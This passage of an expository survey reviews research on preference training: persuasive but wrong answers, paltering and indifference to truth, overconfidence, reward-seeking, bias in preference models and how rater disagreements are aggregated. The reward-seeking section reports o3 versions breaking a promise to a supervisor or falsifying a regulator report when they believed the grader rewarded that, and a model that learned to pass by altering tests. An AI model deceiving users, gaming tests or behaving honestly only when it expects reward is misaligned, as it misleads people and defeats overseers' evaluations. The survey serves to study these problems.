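According to the critics, Wen and colleagues replied that the restrictions were part of the design. They argued that real evaluators also work with shortened texts and limited information, and that the people whose judgements trained the task-specific preference model had not read the full stories either. The critics answered that those people had other information to help them judge an argument, and that the paper never mentioned the restrictions.

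The reply is reasonable for the preference model, since developers do train on labels from people who couldn't check the facts. It is less convincing for the policy, because an experiment can't show that training favours persuasion over truth if the policy has no way to find out what is true.

The formula for the best policy shows why the preference model's information matters. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct and 20 per cent are convincing, independently of whether they are correct. At an optimisation strength of 10, a preference model that adds 0.3 points for a convincing answer and nothing for a correct one raises the share of convincing answers to 83 per cent but leaves the share of correct ones at 50 per cent. People who judge answers by how convincing they are will then approve more of the wrong ones. If the preference model also adds 0.2 points for a correct answer, the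 share of correct answers rises to 88 per cent. This second result requires a policy that can produce the correct answer to each question, which a policy guessing from a shortened story cannot do reliably.

The critics reran one of the three training set-ups but did not repeat any of the tests on people, so the original finding from those tests still stands. People approved many more wrong answers from the trained models, even though they had the passage to check. This shows that training on a signal that cannot detect errors can make those errors more convincing to people with little time, but it does not show that the same happens when the policy and the preference model both have the information they need.

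The programming result is also uncertain. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. Nobody has rerun the experiment without these limits.

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that training on user feedback has already had this effect in real products. They doubt only that the experiment measures how strong the effect is in ordinary training. Its strength probably depends on how often labellers can check what they read. Anthropic's early crowdworkers, for example, did little fact-checking.

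### Claims that stop following beliefs

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied whether preference training makes models indifferent to the truth. The paper takes the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech made without regard for whether it is true.

Their main test takes place in a virtual shop. The assistant has a table of product features, but the shopper sees only the prices and asks for a product with a certain feature. The researchers varied the table so that the cheapest product had the feature, lacked it, or had no entry for it. They compared Llama 3 8B before and after preference training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. A judge model recorded whether each reply claimed that the product had the feature.

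| What the assistant's table said | Claimed the feature, before training | Claimed the feature, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Training multiplied the odds of a positive claim by about 21 when there was no information and by about 16 when the product lacked the feature. As with sycophancy, a slight preference among raters could cause changes this large. For example, if 57 per cent of raters preferred the positive claim, training at an optimisation strength of 10 would multiply the odds by about 17.

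To measure indifference, Liang and colleagues compared what the model claimed with what it believed. They estimated its belief p in a statement from the probability it gave when asked about the fact as a multiple-choice question. They recorded the claim y as 1 if the model asserted the statement and 0 if it denied it. The Bullshit Index is

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |\,\mathrm{corr}(p, y)\,|.$$

The index is 0 if a model's claims follow its beliefs perfectly and 1 if the two are unrelated. A model that always asserts the opposite of what it believes also scores 0, because its claims still depend on its beliefs.

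Suppose a model assigns a 90 per cent probability of being true to half of a set of statements and 10 per cent to the other half. If it asserts nine in ten of the first half and two in ten of the second, its index is 0.30. If training leads it to assert all of the first half and eight in ten of the second, the index rises to 0.67, although its beliefs haven't changed.

In the experiment, the index rose by 0.285 after training. The researchers conclude that the model mostly kept its knowledge of the facts but reported it less faithfully. By the definitions used here, it became less honest as well as less truthful. The index cannot show whether the model became indifferent to truth in general or more likely to say yes, since either change would weaken the correlation.

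The researchers also looked for four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unsupported claims and paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. An assistant palters if it praises an investment fund's past returns but leaves out its high risks. In the shop, paltering increased by 57.8 points and unsupported claims by 55.6. The estimated loss to shoppers from each instance of paltering also nearly doubled.

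The effects were much smaller outside the shop scenarios. The four kinds of language increased by roughly 4 to 10 points on a set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant and on another set about politics. The shop scenarios came from the same earlier project as the trained models, so their larger figures may partly reflect a close match between training and testing.

These categories are also hard to judge. People barely agreed about which answers contained misleading language, though the judge model matched the majority view in 70 to 90 per cent of cases. The figures for claims about product features are more reliable, because the researchers could compare each claim with the assistant's table.

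In the shop, users judged the assistant's help before they could check the feature, much as the preference model in the reading experiment could not check the story. A training signal based on their satisfaction at that moment will favour a pleasing claim over an honest "I don't know", even if users are disappointed later.

### Overconfidence after preference training

A model can also mislead people by sounding surer than its accuracy justifies. Researchers measure this with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into groups by the model's confidence, then compare the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were correct. If group m contains $n_m$ of N answers, the error is

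$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\,\big|.$$

A model that gives 90 per cent confidence to answers that are right 70 per cent of the time has a calibration error of 20 percentage points.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six post-trained open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with their pretrained-only versions. On multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, post-training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points but also raised calibration error from about 6 to 19 points. Formatting the questions as a chat between a user and an assistant raised the error to 22. The comparison can't separate the effect of preference training from the effect of imitating example answers.

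Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, isolated the effect of preference training by comparing models just before and just after it. They asked the models to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread across much of the scale before preference training, but most were near the top after training with either PPO or DPO. In further tests of PPO on six sets of questions, accuracy generally improved but calibration got worse.

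The researchers traced part of the problem to the preference models. They made two copies of each answer and added a high confidence rating (7 to 10) to one and a low rating (0 to 3) to the other. The preference models consistently scored the confident copy higher, even when the original dataset had marked the answer as the worse of a pair. Existing preference datasets rarely contain explicit confidence ratings, so the models may have had little chance to learn what such ratings should mean.

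Even a preference model with no bias towards confident answers can make a policy overconfident. Suppose a policy gives one of two answers a probability of 70 per cent, and that answer is right 70 per cent of the time, so the policy is perfectly calibrated. A preference model that relies on the same evidence might score that answer ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, higher than the other. Training raises the answer's probability to 84 per cent at an optimisation strength of 1, and to almost 100 per cent at a strength of 10. The answer is still right 70 per cent of the time, so the calibration error grows from zero to 14 percentage points and then to about 30.

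Leng and colleagues propose two corrections. One gives the preference model extra training to score high confidence above low confidence on preferred answers, and low above high on rejected ones. The other changes the reward directly. If $\hat r$ is the score without the confidence rating, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, the new reward is

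$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5).$$

With 90 per cent confidence, an answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8 in reward, and one that scores one point below average loses 0.8. This adjustment and the extra training for the preference model both improved calibration compared with ordinary PPO, while keeping accuracy about the same or better. For example, the extra training cut the calibration error on one set of maths problems by 6.4 points.

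These corrections use preference as a substitute for correctness, which works only if preferred answers are usually right. In the bull example, a preference model that scores answer A above average would reward the policy for repeating the myth with more confidence. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) avoids this by using correctness to build the preference pairs that train the policy. In each pair, the preferred version expresses less confidence in incorrect claims and more in correct ones. This requires a way to check the claims, so it doesn't help with questions whose answers nobody can verify.

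Changing the prompt can improve calibration without retraining. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were, on average, 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's. Moving the answer to the user's message before asking for a confidence rating therefore improved calibration, though not to the level of the pretrained models.

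Developers may overlook the problem because standard tests seldom measure calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most tests give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, which rewards confident guessing.

### Doing what the grader rewards

A policy can learn to write convincing answers without any information about who scores them. It could instead form beliefs about what its training rewards and act on them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They studied it at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

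Reward-seeking is hard to observe when the grader, the process that scores a model's output, rewards what users want. A model that follows the grader then behaves exactly like one that follows users. The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader and users. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. If both copies then write code in the style they believe the grader rewards, the grader influences them more than users do.

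The documents had to describe a conflict between what the grader preferred and what users or developers wanted. In early tests, models that learned only about the grader's preference sometimes inferred that users or developers shared it, so following that preference didn't show whom the models were trying to please.

The researchers applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the models' choices changed much less during the run. The trend toward siding with the grader was strong on some tests but weak or uncertain on others.

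The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also describes a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy had learned the opposite.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
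|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version was therefore more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. A similar pattern appeared in a test where the model could falsify a report to regulators. A developer who tested the model only when it expected honesty to be rewarded could badly overestimate how honest it would be elsewhere.

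Reward-seeking is a separate problem from misleading human raters. The grader in the documents was an automated program for scoring code, and nobody tested whether the late version's answers were more persuasive to people. The run also didn't test preference training, so it does not show that human or synthetic preference labels cause reward-seeking. They might, since a preference model is also a grader, but testing that would require a separate experiment.

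The evidence for the trend comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The invented documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend, and the method sometimes gave the wrong answer. When the researchers trained a model to please users, it still appeared to favour the grader slightly on three of four tests. They think this model had learned its preference poorly.

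The method identified models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on programming tasks, and the model learned to pass by altering the tests. On short programming tasks, changing this model's beliefs about the grader shifted its choice of coding style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The documents never mentioned altering tests, so Højmark and colleagues suggested that the model had learned a general tendency to satisfy its grader as well as that particular trick.

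## Whose views and which stereotypes do preference models reward?

Researchers mostly test preference models for fairness by giving them a question with several ready-made answers and comparing the scores. The questions come from opinion surveys and older tests of stereotyping in language models. They cover all three senses of fairness: avoiding stereotypes, treating groups of users equally, and representing people's differing views.

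### Turning a survey into a scoring test

Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open preference models on 493 questions from American opinion surveys by the Pew Research Center. The method scores every possible answer to a question and converts the scores into shares:

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}.$$

Here r(q, c) is the score of answer c to question q. With only two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

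Suppose a survey asks whether governments should ban bullfighting. The table shows invented scores, the shares they produce, and the answers of two invented groups of people.

| Answer | Score | Model's share | City residents | Rural residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely | 2 | 53% | 30% | 20% |
| Probably | 1 | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Probably not | 1 | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Definitely not | 0 | 7% | 20% | 30% |

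For ordered answers like these, Yang uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far along the scale the model's answer shares would have to move, on average, to match the group's. The distance for city residents is 0.49 steps. Dividing that by the largest possible distance, three steps, and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity of 0.84. The similarity for rural residents is 0.70, so this model matches city residents better.

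The spread of the scores also affects the similarities. If every score in the example doubled, the answers would stay in the same order, but the similarities would fall to 0.69 and 0.55. This makes it hard to compare preference models. On a second dataset, PRISM, Yang found that similarity to all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 and depended more on the model than on the group. Some of that range may come from differences in spread rather than in opinion.

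The ranking of groups by how well each model matched them was more consistent across models. Across 60 groups, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.30 for ethnic groups. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. They also matched people earning under $30,000 better than they matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

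These matches do not prove that the models favour those people's opinions. A model that gives all answers similar scores has nearly even shares, so it best matches whichever group is most evenly divided. The models are also old, since Yang collected most of the data in 2024.

Yang then tried to make the models represent particular groups by adding to the prompt a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question with the group's answer filled in. The effects were small, and most models matched a group better without these additions. At least with these models, developers would need some other way to bring different groups' preferences into training.

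### Opposite stereotypes can cancel out

Tests of stereotyping work in a similar way, but their designers have marked which answers are stereotypes. One item in StereoSet, a widely used test, begins "He is an Arab from the Middle East." The first continuation calls him a pacifist, the second says he is probably a terrorist, and the third is about a dog that wants a walk. The third tests whether the model uses the context at all.

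In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) turned such items into preference pairs and tested 27 models. Sixteen were dedicated preference models, and the rest were policies trained with DPO and scored by their implicit rewards. They studied five leading preference models in depth. One, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, looked almost neutral overall when choosing between a stereotype and its opposite. The table converts that model's published log-odds into percentages.

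| Subject of the stereotype | Pairs | Stereotype preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 64% |
| Profession | 827 | 58% |
| Race | 976 | 43% |
| Religion | 78 | 40% |
| All | 2,123 | 51% |

The overall figure is close to 50 per cent because the model favoured stereotypes about gender and profession but avoided those about race and religion. The other four models were similar. All five favoured stereotypes about gender, and four favoured those about profession. Four avoided racial stereotypes and the fifth was neutral. All five tended to avoid religious stereotypes, but there were so few pairs about religion that the result was statistically clear for only one model.

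In the wider group of 16 preference models, 12 clearly favoured gender stereotypes and none clearly avoided them. On race, seven favoured the stereotype and seven favoured its opposite. Avoiding racial stereotypes is therefore typical of leading models but not of preference models in general.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez got different results from another test of gender bias, which compared the "he" and "she" versions of sentences from Winogender, one of the two stereotype tests used on InstructGPT. The Skywork model preferred the male version in 73 per cent of pairs, while Eurus-RM-7B preferred the female version in 65 per cent. ArmoRM-8B had almost no preference, yet it favoured gender stereotypes on StereoSet more than any of the other four models.

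ArmoRM's two results may be compatible. The main Winogender figure averages over many occupations, so a model that always preferred "he" for mechanics and "she" for nurses could appear neutral. StereoSet would count each of those choices as a stereotype.

### Relevance, test format and benchmark rank

A preference model can also avoid stereotypes by rewarding irrelevant answers. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez paired each stereotype with an unrelated sentence, four of the five models preferred the stereotype in 87 to 95 per cent of pairs, presumably because it followed from the context. The fifth, InternLM2-7B, avoided stereotypes most strongly in the first test but preferred the unrelated sentence in 56 per cent of pairs. Across the 16 preference models, those that avoided stereotypes more also tended to have a weaker preference for relevant sentences (a rank correlation of 0.63). The researchers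 warn that best-of-N selection with such a model could reject relevant answers, though they did not test this.

However, InternLM2-7B's behaviour depended heavily on the prompt. When the researchers added an instruction to continue the text, it preferred the relevant stereotype about 87 per cent of the time, much like the other models. It also went from avoiding stereotypes overall to slightly favouring them.

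Other results also changed with the format. On Winogender, a similar instruction reversed 9 to 32 per cent of individual choices and reduced the Skywork model's preference for male versions from 73 to 61 per cent. On a test of everyday moral judgement, a clearer prompt raised one model's accuracy from 39 to almost 100 per cent. But on StereoSet, the direction of the pattern for gender, profession and race mostly stayed the same when the prompt changed.

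Developers often choose a preference model by its rank on a public benchmark, but that rank is a poor guide to whether the model rewards stereotypes. Among 24 models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with avoiding racial stereotypes (0.56) and religious ones (0.52), but the correlation for gender was −0.37 and not statistically significant. That weak trend came from pooling dedicated preference models with DPO policies, which were close to neutral. Among the 13 dedicated models with a benchmark score, the correlation for gender was 0.18.

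The correlation for race disappeared when the researchers compared models built on the same family of base models, so it does not mean that improving a model's benchmark score would make it less biased. The choice of base model may explain the correlation better, which would fit the evidence from Christian and colleagues that preference models inherit values from pretraining.

### African American Language

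Equal treatment also requires a preference model to judge answers equally well however the user writes. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rejected Dialects* by comparing what they call White Mainstream English with African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak.

The researchers used fixed rules to rewrite the prompts and answers in 1,843 preference pairs. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" They assumed that the rewriting would not change which answer was better. One preference model correctly favoured a refusal in the original version, but in the rewritten version it favoured an answer that gave the PIN as 1234.

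All 17 preference models were less accurate on the rewritten pairs. The average drop was 4 percentage points, the largest was 7, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. Mire and colleagues suggest this is partly because the training data contains too little African American Language.

The models also scored the rewritten texts lower, by about 0.4 to 1 standard deviations on average. They may partly have been penalizing unnatural writing, since the rules do not always produce what a speaker would write. In an earlier check, speakers rated the naturalness of texts produced by some of the rules at 3 out of 5. On 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, six models preferred the mainstream version, nine preferred the African American one, and two had no clear preference. But most of those texts were tweets, and none had a prompt, so they were unlike the answers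 that preference models normally score.

When the prompt was in African American Language, all 17 models preferred a reply in mainstream English to the same reply in the user's dialect. This preference is less clearly unfair than the loss of accuracy, which could give some users worse answers to the same question. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English.

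Preference models can also respond to a stated identity. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) reports that adding a short demographic phrase to candidate answers changed which ones the models preferred. This happened with several model architectures, which suggests that the models learned the bias from their training data.

### Truth training and political lean

Preference models can also favour one side of politics. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) reported that preference models trained only to distinguish true statements from false ones usually leaned left.

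The researchers had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and in a similar style. They first scored the statements with three existing preference models trained on ordinary preference data. All three gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The gap was wider in the larger models, though the models also differed in their training.

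They then trained new preference models from three sizes of Pythia, an open language model. Each learned to score correct statements above incorrect ones, using one of four datasets: common misconceptions, facts from Wikipedia, school science, and simple facts written by language models. In 11 of the 12 combinations of size and dataset, left-leaning statements scored higher on average than right-leaning ones.

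Political material in the training data was one possible cause of the lean, but it made up only about 2 per cent of the misconceptions dataset and less than 1 per cent of the others. The lean remained after the researchers removed the political material they had found.

The models might instead have learned a feature of style. If false statements in the training data contained "not" more often, and right-leaning statements did too, a model could penalise both. To check this, the researchers trained a simple model that used only short word sequences. It showed a similar political lean when trained on the facts written by language models, so style may explain the result for that dataset. On the other three datasets, its scores had no clear relation to those of the larger models.

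A third possible explanation is that the left-leaning statements were more often true, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Accuracy could matter on a subject such as climate change, where political positions often include factual claims. But in the truth-trained models, the left lean was more than three times as large on labour unions as on climate change, and right-leaning statements scored higher on the death penalty and taxation.

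Fulay and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned during pretraining which positions tend to go together. For example, a model might associate the style or subjects of scientific writing with one side of politics. The experiment did not test this, and the cause remains unknown. The result comes from small, old models and from statements that another model wrote, so it does not show that training for truthfulness makes current assistants left-leaning.

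### When a biased score produces a biased policy

None of the studies so far in this section shows how training on the biased scores affects a policy. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, for instance, warns only that a biased preference model "may poison the downstream model".

Some biases in a preference model would not change the policy, because training depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt. For example, a preference model could score every answer to a prompt in African American Language half a point lower without affecting the policy. But the loss of accuracy that Mire and colleagues found could affect training, because it changes which of two answers scores higher.

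*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that biased labels can produce a biased policy. In the experiment, a language model recommended one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. The researchers reversed some of the labels in a set of 400 preference pairs for this task so that the stereotypical recommendation won. At each level of bias, they trained five preference models on the altered labels, used each one to select answers, and trained a policy to imitate the selected answers.

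As the researchers reversed more labels, the policies made more stereotypical recommendations for new people. They also began to recommend films according to gender, although the biased labels concerned only jobs. The prompts, candidate answers and training procedure stayed the same, so the labels must have caused the change in behaviour. However, the experiment used selection and imitation instead of reinforcement learning, and its most biased labels were probably more extreme than ordinary ones.

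A different kind of reward, a weighted sum of grades on 89 separate criteria, passed on much less of the bias. One criterion measured whether an answer would change with the person's demographic group, but not which group benefited, so training on the altered labels could add little stereotyping to the reward.

Gaebler and colleagues showed that political lean can also pass from a reward to the model trained on it. When they increased the weight on conservative arguments and reduced the weight on liberal ones, all three models they trained moved towards conservative positions, even on topics left out of training. They chose the strength of this lean, so the experiment doesn't show how large an effect the lean measured by Fulay and colleagues would have.

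Experiments on video generators show the same link under a different training method. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained one video model with several image preference models. They then asked for videos of people doing everyday things such as baking or reading, without specifying a gender. The table gives the share of videos that showed a man, converted from the paper's average gender scores.

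| Preference model used in training | Which gender it favours | Videos showing a man |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | Men | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | Women, slightly | 61% |
| PickScore | Women, slightly | 69% |
| Built to favour men | Men | 98% |
| Built to favour women | Women | 65% |

The last two preference models were trained on the same pairs of men and women but with opposite labels, so their opposite effects are good evidence that the labels were responsible. The model built to favour women made the videos more balanced because the generator had initially shown so few women.

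### An existing preference model widens differences

Developers do not normally add bias on purpose. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested an unaltered preference model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described a person as black or white, or as female or male. For training, they used only pairs where this should not matter, such as requests for cooking instructions.

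The researchers first scored identical answers under both versions of each prompt. On average, an answer scored about 0.24 points higher under the white or male version. Most of this difference is harmless in training because it raises the scores of all the answers to a prompt together.

A smaller part of the difference is not harmless, because the preference model rewarded answers for fitting the gender in the prompt. Answers that the policy had written for a man scored 0.38 points higher under the male prompt than under the female one, while answers it had written for a woman scored only 0.09 points higher under the male prompt. The effect of fitting the prompt's gender was therefore about 0.15 points in each direction.

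Strong optimisation could turn this into a large difference. Suppose a policy initially gives two kinds of answer equally often. If one kind scores 0.15 points higher than the other for men and 0.15 points lower for women, training at an optimisation strength of 10 would make the policy give it to 82 per cent of men and 18 per cent of women.

Demir and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model only on conversations that did not mention people, then trained it with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning made its answers more helpful, but also made its yes-or-no decisions depend more on race and gender. According to ratings by judge models, its written answers also varied more in their advice, tone and assumptions about the person's ability, and commented on race or gender unprompted more often.

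The experiment had no run with an unbiased preference model, so it can't show exactly how much of this came from the biased scores. Some differences might have appeared anyway as the model learned to write fuller answers. But much of the increase was avoidable, because four modified training objectives the researchers tried brought similar gains in helpfulness with smaller differences between groups.

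The most successful of the four compares answers under the same prompt. It takes the answers written for a man, changes words such as "he" to "she", and scores them under the female prompt alongside the answers written for a woman. It does the same in the other direction, then penalises the policy if the average scores differ. This removes the constant advantage of one prompt over the other, so the penalty reflects only differences between the answers. The method slowed the growth of bias, but the policy still treated men and women less evenly than the starting model did.

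These experiments show that biased scores can change how a policy treats gender and race, as well as its political leanings. The effect on a policy is still an assumption for dialect and for the survey opinions that Yang measured.

Measuring that effect would require reading what the policy writes, because tests with fixed answer choices can miss unequal treatment. With another objective, Demir and colleagues trained the policy to predict the same next word for both versions of a prompt. The resulting model did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no fairness tests, but in its own writing it still inserted phrases about the person's race or gender, and its answers to the two versions became less alike as they went on.

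## Can one score represent people who disagree?

A preference model gives an answer one score, regardless of who asked the question or who supplied the labels. When raters disagree, training has to combine their choices, and developers rarely pick the rule for combining them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the standard loss applies the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method.

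### Counting wins

The Borda count, a voting method, scores each answer by the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when raters differ in ways the data do not record, the fitted scores rank answers in the same order as their Borda counts. The proof assumes plenty of labels and a model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

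Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short version of the argument. At the minimum of the loss, a small change to one answer's score cannot improve the fit. This requires the win rate that the model predicts for the answer to equal its actual win rate:

$$\operatorname{average}_{y'}\;\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big) = \text{Borda}(y).$$

The left side grows with r(y), so a higher Borda count always goes with a higher score.

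Suppose a user asks whether governments should ban bullfighting. Answer X defends bullfighting, Y argues for a ban, and Z makes the same case as Y but less well. Of 100 raters, 55 rank the answers X, Y, Z and 45 rank them Y, Z, X. The table shows how many raters prefer each answer in each comparison, and the scores that minimise the loss if all three pairs are compared equally often.

| Answer | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Total wins | Fitted score |
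|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 55 | 55 | 110 | 0 |
| Y | 45 | – | 100 | 145 | 0.53 |
| Z | 45 | 0 | – | 45 | −0.99 |

Y gets the highest score, although most raters prefer X to Y. The fitted model predicts that 63 per cent of people prefer Y to X, but only 45 per cent do. Optimisation then magnifies the error, as it turned a 60 per cent majority into 98 per cent of answers in the bull example. At an optimisation strength of 10, a policy that started by giving the three answers equally often would end up giving Y more than 99 per cent of the time.

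Y wins because everyone prefers it to Z. If the developers had left out Z, X would have scored 0.20 points higher than Y. The result therefore depends on which answers are compared. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often write many versions of the same answer, and that adding near-duplicates can change the scores of other answers. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that are similar to many others, but developers must first decide which answers count as similar.

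The way developers record labels can also change which answer wins. If they keep only the majority verdict on each pair, as Banerjee and colleagues did with their judge's repeated verdicts, training follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of head-to-head contests they win. X wins both of its contests, so it ranks first. *Nash learning from human feedback*, a method that trains the policy to win comparisons directly instead of fitting scores, would also choose X.

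X may not be the fairer choice, because 45 per cent of raters put it last and nobody put Y last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers, and cite the classic criticism that this rewards blandness.

### Strong preferences and dishonest labels

A comparison shows which answer a rater prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training on their preferences makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and seriously harms the students who need the grant.

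Suppose that hearing about the grant is worth 10 points to the 20 per cent of users who could get it and minus 1 point to everyone else. Mentioning it gains 1.2 points per user on average, but 80 per cent of raters vote against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. They also warn that giving more weight to strong feelings could let the people with the most extreme preferences decide.

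Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences, a well-known weakness of the Borda count. In the bullfighting example, supporters of X could claim to prefer the poor answer Z to Y. Each supporter who does this takes a win from Y, and if 36 of the 55 do it, X has the most wins. Paid annotators who see isolated pairs would find this hard to coordinate, but it would be easier for a group of users who can vote publicly on answers and know how developers use the votes.

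### How much the choice of raters matters

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models and score the replies. The models' ranking depended on who rated them. One small Llama model fell seven places when only participants in Asia were counted, and a Mistral model rose seven places when only those in Africa were. Some of this difference is probably chance, because rankings based on 100 people varied a lot from sample to sample.

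The researchers also simulated panels of 100 people choosing one model for everyone. In the American data, the models chosen by all-white panels tended to suit the whole population better than those chosen by representative panels, but suited non-white people less well. The most popular model was the first choice of only 45 per cent of the people who compared it with three others. The models date from 2023, and all the participants spoke English, so the dataset probably understates how much people differ worldwide.

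Recruiting more varied raters does not help if they all see similar answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants read everyday prompts and chose between answers that expressed different values, such as religious or secular advice to someone grieving. Preferences varied widely within every country. But almost all the English answers from 21 models leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and the models' answers matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences.

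When the researchers sampled four answers to a prompt from one model, only 15 per cent of the sets, on average, included an answer that expressed traditional values. Asking the model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60 per cent. They then tested whether training could teach a model each set of values, using labels from a judge model. Fine-tuned models beat the original models only about half the time when trained on ordinary samples, but about 70 to 90 per cent of the time when trained on the varied samples.

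Zhang and colleagues used varied answers to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators. At least ten annotators judged each of 2,582 prompts, so the data show where they disagree. Collecting the data was expensive because annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose training a separate preference model for each group of raters. In their tests, a single model for two groups of equal size predicted 67 per cent of one group's choices and 70 per cent of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, accuracy rose to 72 per cent for the first and fell to 42 per cent for the second, which is worse than guessing.

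Their method can find the groups without demographic information. It starts with several preference models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's labels. Each model then trains on its own raters, and the two steps repeat until the groups settle. If $r_u$ is the score for group u, the policy's objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

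At each step, training finds the group with the lowest average score and updates the policy in that group's favour.

In one test, ordinary training on the ten-to-one data produced a policy that beat the starting model 55 per cent of the time by the majority's standards and 45 per cent by the minority's. MaxMin-RLHF raised these figures to 57.5 and 60 per cent. The evaluation used only 50 prompts. GPT-4 simulated the raters in both groups and judged the results, so the test does not show how well the method works with real people.

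A smaller experiment trained GPT-2 to write film reviews for a majority who wanted positive reviews and a minority who wanted short ones. The new method satisfied both groups, but a review can easily be both positive and short. An answer can't both support and oppose a ban on bullfighting, so on that question the policy has to support the ban in some answers and oppose it in others, or find a compromise.

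The division between answers depends on where each group's scale starts, which is arbitrary. Suppose one group scores X at 2 and Y at 0, while another scores X at 0 and Y at 1. Without a KL penalty, the best policy gives X a third of the time, so that both groups average 0.67 points. Adding one point to both of the second group's scores doesn't change the predictions of its choices, which depend only on score differences, but the best policy then gives X two thirds of the time. Developers therefore have to decide how to compare one group's scores with another's, and they can't work this out from comparisons between answers. A very small group also has as much influence as a very large one.

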